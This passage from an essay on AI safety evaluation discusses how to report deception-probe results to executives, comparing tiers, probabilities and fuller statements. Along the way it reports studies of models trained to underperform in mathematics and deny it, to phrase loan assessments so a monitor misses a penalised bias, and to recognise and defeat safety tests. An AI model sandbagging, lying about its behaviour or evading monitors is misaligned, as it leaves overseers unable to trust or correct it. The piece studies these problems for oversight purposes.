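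Researchers usually substitute planted objectives, but even these are hard to label. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to fool the monitor or just have picked up a habit. Until we know which, we can't tell whether a deception probe that did not flag this model was right.

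The same doubt affects published detection rates. One model in the FIBS study had learned to underperform in mathematics and deny it. The probe barely distinguished its false denials from honest ones (an AUROC of 63%). Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal of underperforming in that setting. Their supporting tests include one in which the AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They may well be right, but a developer could explain away almost any miss like this, far more easily than a cancer researcher could claim that a patient didn't really have a tumour.

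Cooney and colleagues identify a circularity that makes the problem worse. Researchers have to detect a lie to establish that a test model is lying, for example by reading the model's written reasoning. The test set therefore leaves out any lie that no existing method can detect, so a detection rate measured on it is probably too high for the cases that matter most.

Interpretability evidence also goes out of date much faster than medical evidence. A good trial of a blood pressure drug stays relevant for decades because human bodies hardly change. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors, which used activations or output probabilities, on models trained to lie, and got median AUROCs between 62% and 75%. They concluded that such tools could not yet support confident claims about what a model believes. In October, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a more elaborate probe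 on a far larger dataset and reported a median AUROC of 91% on eight models, seven of which came from the June study.

A low tier assigned in June would have been out of date within four months. The October result may not last either, since the next model could differ from the 27-billion-parameter one the team used. A tier would also hide a weakness in that result, which is that a much simpler measure did just as well. That measure was the model's own leaning towards "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had answered truthfully. The testers also asked about specific goals, so an auditor would need to know what to ask.

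Unlike a chemical, a capable model might behave differently because someone is testing it. Smith and colleagues worry about models that recognise a safety test and act to defeat it. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their models to evade the detectors, but consider doing so an important next step. Intelligence work is a closer parallel here than chemical testing, because the other side often has something to hide.

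It also matters who assigns the tier. AI companies often grade their own models, whereas IARC's experts don't make the products they classify, such as bacon. Barrett and colleagues compare a developer writing a safety case to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does no harm as long as a prosecutor argues back. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved credited the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

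Few outsiders have a right to examine AI systems and challenge the safety claims made about them. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions. They note that outside evaluators get access before release only through voluntary arrangements, mostly without access to the model's internals. US intelligence agencies also grade their own judgements, but after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate, Congress required evaluations of whether their reports properly express uncertainty.

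AI researchers can plant the problem they want to detect, which doctors could not ethically do with cancer patients. A good report would therefore include error rates for planted objectives.

### Three ways to report the result

The company could send the chief executive only the tier. It could instead send only a probability, such as "2.2% chance of a hidden objective". Or it could write a fuller statement:

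> The probe raised no alarm on the October version of the model when we asked about 40 possible hidden objectives in English chats without tools. In tests, it caught 12 of 20 planted objectives (60%, 95% interval from 36% to 81%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 100 clean models. The method is at Tier 4 of 5. We would need to reassess this result if the model were trained further or given tools, or if an outside team's tests found an objective that the probe misses.

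The table compares how well each format would prevent the seven misreadings. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, since no experiment has compared these formats.

| Misreading | Tier only | Probability only | Full statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty taken for size of danger | No | Partly | Partly |
| Method's grade taken for the claim's | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low grade taken for absence of a problem | No | Yes | Mostly |
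| Confidence taken for probability | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Grade carried over to a new model or use | No | No | Yes |
| Tier used as automatic permission | No | No | Partly |
| Grades combined as if independent | No | No | Partly |

The tier alone prevents none of them, though it remains a cheap way to sort findings.

Reporting only a probability leaves no grade to misread. But somebody has to choose the starting suspicion, and readers can't tell from the final figure what they chose. With the 60% probe, a company that starts at 20% would report 9.5%, while one that starts at 2% would report 0.9% and fall below its own limit. A developer eager to release could get the answer it wanted by starting lower, without changing the probe. The number also seems reusable, so people could paste it into next year's safety case or multiply it by another team's number. They could also read a figure just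 under 1% as permission to release.

The full statement separates the evidence from the starting suspicion, so readers can apply their own starting suspicion. For someone who starts at 5%, the interval for the detection rate leaves a suspicion between just over 1% and 3.4%. Even the lower figure is above the company's limit. Naming the version and the setting makes it harder to reuse the result for a model with tools. The last sentence follows Directive 203, which tells analysts to identify, where appropriate, the signs that would change how uncertain a major judgement is.

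It still doesn't include how much damage a hidden objective could do, or what this probe has in common with the company's other tests. It could also lead a reader to mistake the 5% false alarm rate for the chance that the model has a hidden objective, or to think "60%" means that the model is 60% safe. Adding a sentence such as "If you thought the chance was 5% before this test, you should now think it is about 2%" might help.

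The company would also have to build 120 test models, find outsiders to check them, and persuade a busy person to read about 80 words instead of four. Someone will shorten the statement anyway. Barrett and colleagues accept that some readers need a one-page version of a safety case, as long as it stays true to the original argument. Putting the claim first and the tier near the end would at least make a shortened version more likely to keep the claim.
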